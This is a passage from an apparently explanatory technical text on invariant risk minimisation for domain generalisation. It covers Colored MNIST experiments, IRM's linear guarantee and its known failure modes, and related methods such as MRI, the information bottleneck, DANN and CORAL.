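|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| $\tfrac{30}{31} X_2$ | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Always 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The IRMv1 objective is 30 for exposure and about $1.94 + 0.78\lambda$ for the device's reading. The reading has a much lower objective at $\lambda = 1$, and exposure has the lower one only when $\lambda$ is above about 36. The pooled rule that uses both inputs has a slightly lower risk and penalty than the reading alone, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 41 before exposure alone does better than that rule. The penalty is small because the best weight differs so little between the two environments, whereas predictions made without the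 device are much less accurate.

If $\lambda$ is so large that only predictors with zero penalty remain, a rule $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ must make the derivative zero for both values of $s$. Only $X_1$ and the rule that always predicts 0 do this. Of these, $X_1$ has the lower risk, so IRMv1 finds the invariant predictor from two environments.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test the method on images. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The digit determines a preliminary label, which is then flipped with probability 0.25 to give the final label. Each image is coloured red or green based on its final label, but the colour disagrees with that label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), each training environment has 25,000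 images and the test environment has 10,000.

Like the noise $N$ in the dust example, the random flips limit how well the stable feature can predict the label, so even a classifier that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. The table shows how often each cue gives the correct label.

| | Training, 20% disagreement | Training, 10% disagreement | Both pooled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
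| Colour is right | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape is right | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is right when the two conflict | 43% | 25% | 35% | 96% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. In the pool, shape is right and colour wrong in $0.75 \times 0.15 = 11.25\%$ of images, and the reverse is true in $0.25 \times 0.85 = 21.25\%$, so when the two disagree, shape is right 35% of the time. The most accurate pooled rule therefore always follows colour, and it scores 85% on the training environments and 10% on the test environment.

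The first and third rows also show why IRM should reject colour. A given colour implies a different probability of the label in each training environment, whether or not the model also uses shape. Only shape on its own implies the same probability in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks with each method. Ahuja and colleagues later repeated the experiment. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, with standard deviations for the test environment.

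| Method | Original, training | Original, test | Ahuja and colleagues, training | Ahuja and colleagues, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% ± 0.6 | 84.9% | 10.5% ± 0.7 |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% ± 2.5 | 59.3% | 62.8% ± 9.6 |
| Pooled ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% ± 0.4 | 71.8% | 71.4% ± 0.7 |

Pooled ERM did about as badly as the calculation predicts. In the original experiment, its training accuracy was above 85%, the highest expected accuracy for any rule based on colour and shape, so the network had probably memorised some of the training images. IRM was less accurate than ERM in training but about 50 percentage points more accurate at test. The greyscale network is a reference point rather than a competing method, because removing the colour requires already knowing that colour is the misleading cue.

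The original IRM network was nearly, but not completely, invariant. For the same output, the share of images with each label still differed between environments, mostly where the output was very high or very low. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images fall in those ranges to estimate such small differences.

Ahuja and colleagues also made three similar datasets, with coloured clothing, coloured geometric shapes, and patches of noise whose position was correlated with the label. IRM reached 55%, 52% and 64% on their test environments, against 22%, 10% and 20% for pooled ERM. IRM's standard deviations were again large, between 6 and 12 points. Its 52% on the geometric shapes is close to guessing, so it had stopped relying on colour there without learning much from shape.

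### How the researchers chose the settings

IRMv1 needs a value for $\lambda$, and the IRM results on Colored MNIST depended on a hyperparameter search that used the test environment. Kamath and colleagues report that the original team chose the hyperparameters for pooled ERM arbitrarily. For IRMv1, the team trained networks with random settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments.

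The search covered 50 trials, according to *Fishr* (2021), a later paper that reuses the settings. The selected $\lambda$ was about 91,257, but it applied only after 190 training steps. Before that, the network trained with a much weaker penalty or none. The short sample program in the original paper gives the penalty a similar relative weight by multiplying the risk by 0.00001 before adding the penalty.

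The score of 66.9% therefore shows that IRMv1 can produce a nearly invariant network under some settings. Domain generalisation requires a developer to find those settings without labelled test data, and the score is not evidence that this was possible. When Kamath and colleagues ran IRMv1 with random settings, it still clearly beat pooled ERM on test loss, but the network with the best training objective performed poorly.

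*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that most earlier work on domain generalisation methods had selected models only on data from the test environment. Selecting them on a separate validation environment is difficult with Colored MNIST, because it has only three environments and none to spare.

### The linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues prove one guarantee for new environments, their Theorem 9. It assumes that the data in each environment come from the equations

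$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e).$$

The model receives only $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and the mixing matrix $S$ is the same in every environment. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of the stable features $Z_1^e$. The other features, $Z_2^e$, can depend on $Z_1^e$ and on the noise in any way, and this dependence can change between environments. A linear map must be able to recover $Z_1$ from $X$. In the dust example, $Z_1$ is exposure, $Z_2$ is the device's reading, and $S$ leaves them unmixed.

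Suppose there are $d$ inputs and $\Phi$ is a matrix of rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ dimensions of the input and discards $d - r$. By the theorem, if the training environments are in "linear general position", a classifier on $\Phi$ that is optimal in all of them is invariant across all environments. With unlimited data, solving the problem on the training environments then solves it for all the others.

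Linear general position is a requirement that the environments differ enough. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the weights of some candidate predictor and those of the invariant one. Half the gradient of the candidate's squared error in environment $e$ is

$$q_e(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big]\,\delta - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e \varepsilon^e\big].$$

The candidate looks optimal in that environment only if $\Phi$ discards the direction $q_e(\delta)$, since otherwise adjusting the classifier would lower the error. The requirement is that for every non-zero $\delta$, the vectors $q_e(\delta)$ from the training environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Since $\Phi$ discards only $d - r$ dimensions, it can't discard all these vectors, so every wrong candidate fails in at least one environment. Two random halves of the same dataset would not help meet the requirement, because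 both give the same vector.

The number of training environments must also exceed $d - r + d/r$. With $d = 100$ inputs, a representation that keeps $r = 10$ dimensions needs more than 100 environments, and one that keeps 50 needs more than 52. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that with enough environments, almost every choice of the matrices $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]$ satisfies the requirement.

The dust example is one of the exceptions. For $\delta = (1, 0)$, the vector $q_e(\delta)$ is $(s, 0)$ in every environment, because a single number sets the variance of both the exposure and the noise. The vectors therefore span only one dimension, however many values of $s$ the data include, and the theorem requires two. IRMv1 still finds the right answer from two environments, as calculated above, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

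Simulations supported the same conclusion. Arjovsky and colleagues extended the dust example to ten stable and ten unstable inputs and drew 1,000 examples from each of three environments. The theorem would require more than twelve environments for a representation that keeps ten dimensions. They tested eight versions, with and without mixed inputs, hidden common causes, and label noise that varied between environments. In all eight versions, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than pooled ERM and ICP.

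Compared with the results for ICP, the theorem does not require a causal graph, normal distributions or a particular kind of intervention, and it allows inputs that mix stable and unstable features. It still requires the noise to be independent of the stable features, and hidden common causes can violate this requirement. In the earlier example where a hidden variable $H$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, the expected label given $X$ is $2X - A$. This expectation differs between the environments $A = -1$ and $A = 1$, so $X$ fails both IRM's test and ICP's.

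### Beyond linear models

The theorem does not cover neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each additional environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible representations, so that enough varied environments would leave only the invariant one. They write that they could not state a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it usually holds. They add that even the linear result is pessimistic, because the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the representation.

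Kamath and colleagues point out another reason the theorem does not cover Colored MNIST, namely that random label flips are not independent noise added to a linear signal. To analyse the task exactly, they reduced it to two binary inputs, one for shape and one for colour, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. With unlimited data, the pooled rule outputs $-0.31$ when shape indicates $+1$ and colour $-1$, so it follows colour. IRM and its scalar version both output $0.5$ or $-0.5$, depending only on shape. In the test environment, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.985 for the pooled rule, 0.375 for the IRM rule and 0.5 for always predicting 0. Two training environments are enough for this result, but it depends on the flip rates. With other rates, the scalar version produces a different rule.

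Linear models can also miss a relationship that holds in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is normally distributed around zero with a variance that changes between environments. The input determines the label in the same way everywhere, yet the only invariant linear rule is to predict 0. They suggest lowering $\lambda$ when a model is too simple for its task, which brings IRM closer to pooled training.

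They also expect pooled training to do well on many ordinary tasks. When people label images by looking at them, the label depends on the image in nearly the same way in every environment, and some predictor may have almost no error in any of them. Given enough data from enough environments, pooled training could then find an invariant predictor without IRM. They see more need for IRM when the label does not come from the input, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

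## Where invariant risk minimisation fails to find the invariance

Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear regression with enough varied environments. Other researchers soon found failures outside those conditions, some in examples as small as those that had motivated IRM. In these failures, a rule that uses unstable features sometimes satisfies IRM's exact definition and sometimes satisfies only the practical version, IRMv1.

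### Too few environments for the unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a classification model in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the features follow normal distributions:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The stable features $z_c$ have the same $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ in every environment, while the unstable features $z_e$ have $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ that differ between environments. The model receives an input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$ from which it could in principle recover all the features. There are $d_e$ unstable features and $E$ training environments, each with unlimited data.

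Suppose first that $f$ and the representation are linear. If $E > d_e$, then except in a few special arrangements of the environments, every non-trivial predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint does not use the unstable features. If $E \le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features also satisfies the constraint, and it has a lower risk than the best rule based on stable features alone. IRM selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those that satisfy the constraint, so it selects one that uses unstable features.

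A small example with two equally common labels shows why. It has one stable feature with average $y$ and two unstable features, all with variance 1. The unstable features have averages $(2y, y)$ in the first training environment and $(y, 2y)$ in the second. Neither has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has average $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so the best classifier using the sum is the same in both.

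| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy where the unstable averages are $(-2y, -y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the unstable features | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Stable feature and the sum | 99.0% | 6.8% |

All three rules satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM picks the last. A third training environment with averages $(3y, y)$ would expose the problem, because the sum then has average $4y$, and no other weighting of the two features works in all three environments. In general, Rosenfeld and colleagues look for weights $p$ and a number $\tilde\mu$ such that

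$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, \tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

These are $E$ equations in $d_e + 1$ unknowns, so they have a non-zero solution whenever $E \le d_e$.

This problem is worse for tasks with more unstable features. Colored MNIST has only one, colour, so its two training environments are enough. Photographs of animals might have hundreds, including lighting, vegetation and camera angle. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the number of unstable features, $d_e$, to be far larger than the number of training environments, $E$, in most high-dimensional data.

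### Invariant only near the training data

Adding more environments does not solve the problem if the representation can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant rule on nearly all training examples and like the pooled rule elsewhere.

The construction relies on the geometry of high-dimensional data. With variance 1, nearly all samples from a normal distribution with $d_e$ dimensions lie about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its average. Slightly larger balls around the training averages, with radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ for some $\epsilon > 1$, therefore contain almost all the training data. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the stable features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier uses them as pooled training would. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

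$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}/8\big).$$

For $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is about 4% with 100 unstable features and less than one in a trillion with 1,000.

The IRMv1 penalty for this predictor is proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$, apart from factors that grow much more slowly. Using all the features outside the balls reduces its risk by an amount roughly proportional to $p_\epsilon$, which is much larger than $p_\epsilon^2$ when $p_\epsilon$ is tiny. The predictor can therefore do better on the training objective than the truly invariant rule, unless $\lambda$ is very large.

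When a new environment's averages are far enough from all the training averages, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor acts like the pooled rule. If the unstable features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no real improvement over pooled training in this setting. Pooled training already does well when new environments resemble the training ones, and IRM may fail in the same way as pooled training when they differ.

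Kamath and colleagues point out that this example needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise which inputs belong to each. If the environments overlapped, the same inputs would occur with different label frequencies in different environments, which is the evidence IRM uses. The theorem also proves only that the bad predictor exists, and a neural network trained by gradient descent may never find it. The theorem still rules out a general guarantee based on a small penalty and a low training risk.

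### A rule that IRMv1 accepts and IRM rejects

In Kamath and colleagues' two-input version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 with a large penalty finds the shape rule at the original flip rates. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that shape disagrees with the label, which is the same in every environment, and $\beta$ the probability that colour disagrees with it, which varies. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 failed when they changed $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.1 and used training environments with $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

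Let $a$ be the prediction when both cues indicate $+1$, and $b$ the prediction when shape indicates $+1$ and colour $-1$. The other two predictions are $-a$ and $-b$. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

$$a^2(1-\alpha-\beta+2\alpha\beta) + b^2(\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta) = a(1-\alpha-\beta) + b(\beta-\alpha).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so if the equation holds for two values of $\beta$, it holds for all of them. Matching the coefficients of $\beta$ gives

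$$(1-2\alpha)(a^2-b^2) = a-b,$$

so either $a = b$ or $a + b = 1/(1-2\alpha)$. The first case contains the rules that use shape alone. The second contains rules that also use colour. These have a zero penalty in every environment, even though the label frequencies behind their predictions change with $\beta$.

The second case has real solutions only if $1 - 8\alpha + 8\alpha^2 \ge 0$, so $\alpha$ must be below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original Colored MNIST uses $\alpha = 0.25$, which lies between these limits, so the problem could not appear there.

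The table gives the losses (half the squared error) for $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Training, $\beta = 0.2$ | Training, $\beta = 0.25$ | New, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

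Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for pooled ERM in the new environment, but the model's predictions imply 0.30. Raising $\lambda$ here makes the rule depend more on colour, and IRMv1 has a higher loss in the new environment than pooled training. More training environments help only if the average of $\beta$ across them is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

The failure affects confidence rather than accuracy. All the rules except the last follow shape whenever the cues conflict, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment, and a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice any difference between them.

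Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks on coloured digits. With the new rates, IRMv1 lost the clear advantage over pooled training that it had with the original rates. The two methods had about the same test loss, although the exact calculation suggests that IRMv1 should do worse. For each method, the network with the best training objective did about as badly as always predicting 0. IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible in a network that processed shape and colour separately, as the two-input model assumes.

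### Choosing between two invariant predictors

Exact IRM avoids the colour rule, but it can still select the wrong predictor when more than one is invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. The relation between the label and both inputs together changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

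The environments differ in how often $X_2$ is zero, which happens with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$. The rule $0.3X_1$ always has a loss of 0.47, while $0.3X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $X_2$. As $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the loss of $0.3X_2$ rises to 0.50, the same as for always predicting 0. In medicine, $X_2$ could be a test that usually gives a clear result in the training hospitals but is usually inconclusive in the next one. A clear result means the same thing in every hospital, but the test is less useful where clear results are rare.

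IRM could avoid this error by requiring the joint distribution of the label and the features to be the same in every environment. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict for many problems, because no predictor can satisfy it when label proportions differ between environments.

### Sampling noise and memorisation

The calculations so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, the measured relation between shape and label differs slightly between environments even when the true relation is identical, so requiring exact invariance excludes the correct rule.

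Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time. They changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similar changes to the rates for colour. An error of half a percentage point is typical for a sample of about 7,500 examples. The best predictions from shape are then $\pm 0.510$, $\pm 0.490$ and $\pm 0.498$, so no single shape rule is optimal in all three environments. With the penalty as an exact constraint, the only solution was to predict 0. IRMv1 was hardly affected at a moderate $\lambda$, but above a certain $\lambda$ it abruptly switched to predicting 0. So $\lambda$ must be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough that sampling noise doesn't cause this switch, and the upper limit depends on the amount of data.

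Large networks can make the IRMv1 penalty zero by memorising the training set. For squared error, the derivative in the penalty is the average of $2(\Phi(x) - y)\Phi(x)$. If the network outputs the correct label for every training example, each term is zero, whichever features the network used. The training error is then zero too. Neither part of the objective can be negative, so the network minimises the objective for every value of $\lambda$.

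Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a version for networks that fit the data almost perfectly. Let $g$ be the derivative of an environment's risk with respect to the dummy multiplier, and suppose that this derivative changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the multiplier. Moving the multiplier by $g/L$ in the right direction then lowers the risk by at least $g^2/(2L)$. Because the risk cannot fall below zero,

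$$g^2 \le 2L\,R^e.$$

A low training risk guarantees a small invariance penalty. On Colored MNIST, a network has to memorise thousands of randomly flipped labels to reach a risk near zero. On ordinary photographs, where nearly all labels are correct, large networks often fit the training data almost perfectly, and the penalty then has little effect.

### When the stable features determine the label

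A perfect fit also causes problems for exact IRM. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tasks by whether the stable features contain all the information in the input about the label. They do in the cow example but not in the dust example.

Suppose the shape score is $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, and the background score lies between $-1$ and $1$ in every training environment. A classifier with a weight of 1 on shape and 0.5 on background labels every training picture correctly. With the error rate as the loss, it is therefore optimal in every environment and satisfies IRM's constraint. Adding environments with backgrounds in the same range would not change this. If a cow appears against a background with a score of $-3$, its total is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and the classifier labels it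 a camel.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in linear classification of this kind, whether pooled training and IRM succeed depends on the support of the features, meaning the set of values that can occur. Both methods succeed if the stable and unstable features all stay within the training support, even with a classifier that uses the background, but fail if only the stable features do.

If even the stable features can take new values at test time, and a gap separates the two classes in training, no algorithm can guarantee success. For example, every cow in the training data might have two shape scores near $(1, 1)$, and every camel might have scores near $(-1, -1)$. The rules "the first score is positive" and "the sum of the scores is positive" both identify the cows perfectly, but the first would classify a new animal with scores of $(1, -2)$ as a cow and the second would classify it as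 a camel. Linear regression is easier in this respect, because numerical labels determine the slope even when the inputs cover a narrow range.

### The information bottleneck

Ahuja and colleagues address the case where only the background takes new values by adding an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little information as possible, measured by entropy, while still predicting the label. If shape and background each take two values, with cows and camels equally common, shape alone has an entropy of 1 bit. If the background matches the shape 90% of the time, shape and background together have about 1.47 bits. Among the representations that allow a perfect prediction, shape alone has the lowest entropy.

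The bottleneck cannot replace invariance. Suppose the label depends on a combination of two stable features and some noise, and one unstable feature predicts the label better than both of them together. The unstable feature has an entropy of 1 bit and the stable pair has 2, so the bottleneck would favour the wrong one. The invariance constraint rejects it because its relation to the label changes. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two requirements. In practice, they add the variance of the network's output to the IRMv1 objective in place of entropy:

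$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big).$$

The variance term also speeds up the slow correction of shortcuts that Nagarajan and colleagues described. In a two-feature example where the background matched the label 90% of the time, it reduced the weight on the background to 0.1% of the weight on shape. With ordinary gradient descent, the ratio was still at least 9% after the same training time.

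The table gives test accuracies for four tasks. Terra Incognita is the camera-trap collection from Beery and colleagues, and COCO is a collection of everyday photographs.

| Task | Pooled ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, shape determines the label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
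| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the two digit tasks agree with the theory. IRM helps only when the labels are noisy, the bottleneck alone is enough when shape determines the label, and the combination does well in both cases. On both photograph tasks, however, the combination did worse than the bottleneck alone. It was also unreliable in a synthetic test where the stable features determined the label. Its error was 0% with three training environments and 43% with six, against 2% for the bottleneck alone. For the original Colored MNIST, Ahuja and colleagues followed Arjovsky and colleagues' tuning procedure, which used the test environment.

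### Comparing outputs for the same label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the gap between IRM and IRMv1 to the way IRM enforces invariance. Let $o$ be the predictor's output. For squared error, exact IRM requires

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid o] = o$$

in each environment. The right-hand side is the same number everywhere, so the left-hand sides must agree with each other. IRMv1 checks only that

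$$\mathbb{E}_e[oY] = \mathbb{E}_e[o^2],$$

and here both sides can change together. For the colour-dependent rule that IRMv1 selects in the two-input example, both are about 0.698 in the first training environment and 0.665 in the second.

Their alternative, MRI, reverses the condition by requiring the average output for each label, $\mathbb{E}_e[o \mid Y]$, to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, compares $\mathbb{E}_e[oY]$ directly between environments. The colour-dependent rule fails this constraint because its values, 0.698 and 0.665, differ, while the shape rule satisfies it with 0.64 in both. For linear models the constraint is linear in the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false solution. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all $d_s$ unstable features if there are more than $d_s$ sufficiently varied environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues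 found the same threshold for IRM, but Huh and Baidya's proof does not need normal distributions.

In exchange, the distributions of the label and of the stable features must not change between environments. The dust example breaks this condition. For the correct rule, which uses exposure alone, $\mathbb{E}_e[X_1Y]$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 rejects it. The only linear rules MRI-v1 accepts are uncorrelated with the label, and the best of these always predicts 0. IRMv1 with a large penalty solves this example.

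Huh and Baidya compared the methods on three image tasks. The first used pictures of overlapping waves, in which the coarse pattern had a stable relation to the label and the fine texture had an unstable one. The other two were Colored MNIST with the original rates and a version with less label noise. They trained each method with a penalty and with an augmented Lagrangian. The penalty method adds the squared violation of the constraint to the loss, as IRMv1 normally does. The augmented Lagrangian method also keeps a running total of past violations, so it can enforce the constraint without a huge penalty weight. The table gives test accuracies, with test risks (average cross-entropy losses) in brackets.

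| Method | Waves | Original Colored MNIST | Less label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 50% (1.16) | 10% (1.44) | 80% (0.73) |
| IRMv1, penalty | 52% (0.69) | 23% (0.69) | 52% (0.69) |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 77% (0.51) | 66% (0.69) | 91% (0.47) |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 85% (0.46) | 63% (0.66) | 86% (0.40) |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 86% (0.47) | 65% (0.64) | 90% (0.29) |
| ERM with the unstable cue randomised | 86% (0.47) | 74% (0.58) | 94% (0.24) |

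A model that gives both classes a probability of 50% for every input has a risk of 0.69. IRMv1 trained with the penalty method had this risk on all three tasks, in both training and test, so it had collapsed to a nearly constant prediction. On the original Colored MNIST it was still right 73% of the time in training and 23% at test, which suggests the tiny remaining differences in its output followed colour.

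The table's results come from one choice of settings. Arjovsky and colleagues had reached 66.9% with the penalty method after their search. IRMv1 also improved greatly under the augmented Lagrangian method, so the collapse came at least partly from the optimisation procedure. MRI-v1 was much less sensitive to the choice of procedure. On two photographic benchmarks, VLCS and Terra Incognita, neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 did significantly better than pooled training.

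### Conditions under which exact IRM is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, offer the strongest theoretical defence of the method. They divide the input into a stable part $X_1$ and a remainder $X_2$, and consider every possible environment in which $P(Y \mid X_1)$ keeps its given form. They then prove that any solution to the exact two-level problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk over all these environments, under four conditions for squared error:

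1. Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover all values of $X_1$.
3. The representation has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$.
4. The probability density of the label given $X_1$ is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy loss, the fourth condition is instead that at least two labels must be possible for every value of $X_1$. The theorem does not require linear relations, normal distributions or a particular causal graph, and it allows any continuous representation. Toyota and Fukumizu define invariance by the whole distribution of the label given the features, which is stricter than the definition Arjovsky and colleagues use.

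The theorem is consistent with the failures above. The sum of unstable features in the first example is invariant across the training environments but generally not in others, which violates the first condition. The choice between two invariant inputs also violates that condition, because the theorem's set of environments includes ones where the relation between $X_2$ and the label no longer holds. The condition on possible labels excludes tasks in which shape determines the label.

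The third condition is easy to meet by choosing a large enough representation, but the first assumes much of what a developer would want to prove. Toyota and Fukumizu write that nobody has yet found which training environments satisfy it in their general setting. Kamath and colleagues give a partial answer for narrower families of environments. If inputs and labels take finitely many values and their probabilities are an analytic function of some parameters, almost any two environments reveal all the invariances that exact IRM can use. An analytic function is so smooth that its values in a small region determine the whole function. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities may change in a new way outside the training range.

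The proof also assumes that someone has solved the two-level problem exactly, so it does not cover IRMv1.

### Repairs and the data used to test them

Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM's performance can fall sharply when the environment strongly influences both the label and the unstable feature. To fix this, they add a requirement that distributions conditional on the label match across environments. Their only evidence for the fix comes from variants of Colored MNIST that they designed to expose the failure.

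Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, tested a fix on a wider range of data. IRMv1 averages the squared gradients of the environments, whereas their penalty squares the average size of the gradients. If two environments have gradients of 4 and 0, the first penalty is 8 and the second is 4. They argue mathematically that the new penalty favours a risk that stays constant over ranges of environments. However, their theory gives a guarantee in new environments only if the training environments cover every environment where the model may be used and the penalty weight varies with the representation.

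In one test, models learned to predict the prices of houses built up to 1950 and then predicted those of newer houses. Each decade of construction served as an environment. The mean squared error on the newer houses was 0.82 for ordinary IRM and 0.44 for both the repaired version and pooled ERM, so the repair removed IRM's harm but gave no advantage over pooling. A variant that inferred the environments from the year of construction had a lower error of 0.34.

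The results were different for recognising smiles in celebrity portraits, where Lai and Wang had made smiling correlate with gender. Test accuracy was 64.0% for pooled ERM, 82.5% for ordinary IRM and 83.5% for the repaired version. Nearly all the gain came from ordinary IRM, which used each person's gender as the environment. In a third test, models trained on satellite data from outside Africa classified land cover at African locations. The variant that inferred environments, this time from latitude and longitude, scored 63.8%, against 61.5% for pooled ERM.

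Yoshida and Slavakis address the lack of variety among training environments. They square the gradient for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution. They can then combine the environments' penalties using weights that add to 1 but may be negative, and minimise the largest combination. If two environments have penalties of 1 and 2 and the lowest permitted weight is $-1$, the largest combination is $2 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 3$. This imitates an environment that differs from the first more than the second does. Another version penalises the variance of the penalties across environments.

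Both versions reportedly outperformed earlier IRM variants consistently on synthetic data and four image datasets, both in accuracy and in how well predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies. When labels are noisy, however, individual gradients are non-zero even for the correct invariant rule, so giving the new penalty a large weight pushes that rule towards predicting 0. The penalty also doesn't solve the memorisation problem, because when a network fits every training example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, and so is every combination of the environments' penalties.

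## Matching features or losses across environments

IRM requires one final classifier to be optimal in every environment. Other methods also add a penalty to the pooled loss, but they use it to equalise the distribution of the features, the distribution of the features within each class, or the loss itself across environments.

A new version of the earlier hospital example shows how these requirements differ. Suppose 20% of patients at hospital A and 60% at hospital B have a disease. At both hospitals, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. A model predicts the disease whenever it finds the shadow.

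| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients with the shadow | 32% | 56% |
| Share of sick patients with the shadow | 80% | 80% |
| Share of healthy patients with the shadow | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate of the model | 20% | 20% |
| Share of patients with the shadow who are sick | 50% | 86% |

A method that requires equal feature distributions rejects the shadow, because it is more common at B. Methods that require equal distributions within each class, or equal losses, accept it. IRM rejects it, because patients with the shadow are more likely to be sick at B than elsewhere.

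### Matching the distribution of all features

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, train three networks together. A feature extractor $g$ computes the representation, a classifier $h$ predicts the label from it, and a discriminator $d$ estimates the probability that the features came from the first environment and not the second. The objective for two environments is

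$$\min_{g,\,h}\; \max_{d}\;\; R(h \circ g) + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_1\big[\log d(g(X))\big] + \mathbb{E}_2\big[\log\big(1 - d(g(X))\big)\big]\Big),$$

where $R$ is the classification loss on the labelled data. The expression in brackets is high when the discriminator identifies the environments correctly. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise it and the feature extractor to lower it. With the best possible discriminator, the expression equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions, minus a constant. This divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical.

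CORAL (correlation alignment), from Sun and Saenko, needs no discriminator. It compares the covariance matrices $C_e$ of the $k$ features in each pair of environments:

$$\sum_e R^e(h \circ g) + \gamma \sum_{e < f} \frac{1}{4k^2}\, \|C_e - C_f\|_F^2.$$

The last factor is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. Both methods began in domain adaptation, where they match a labelled environment to an unlabelled one. In domain generalisation, developers apply them to the training environments and hope the match extends to a new environment.

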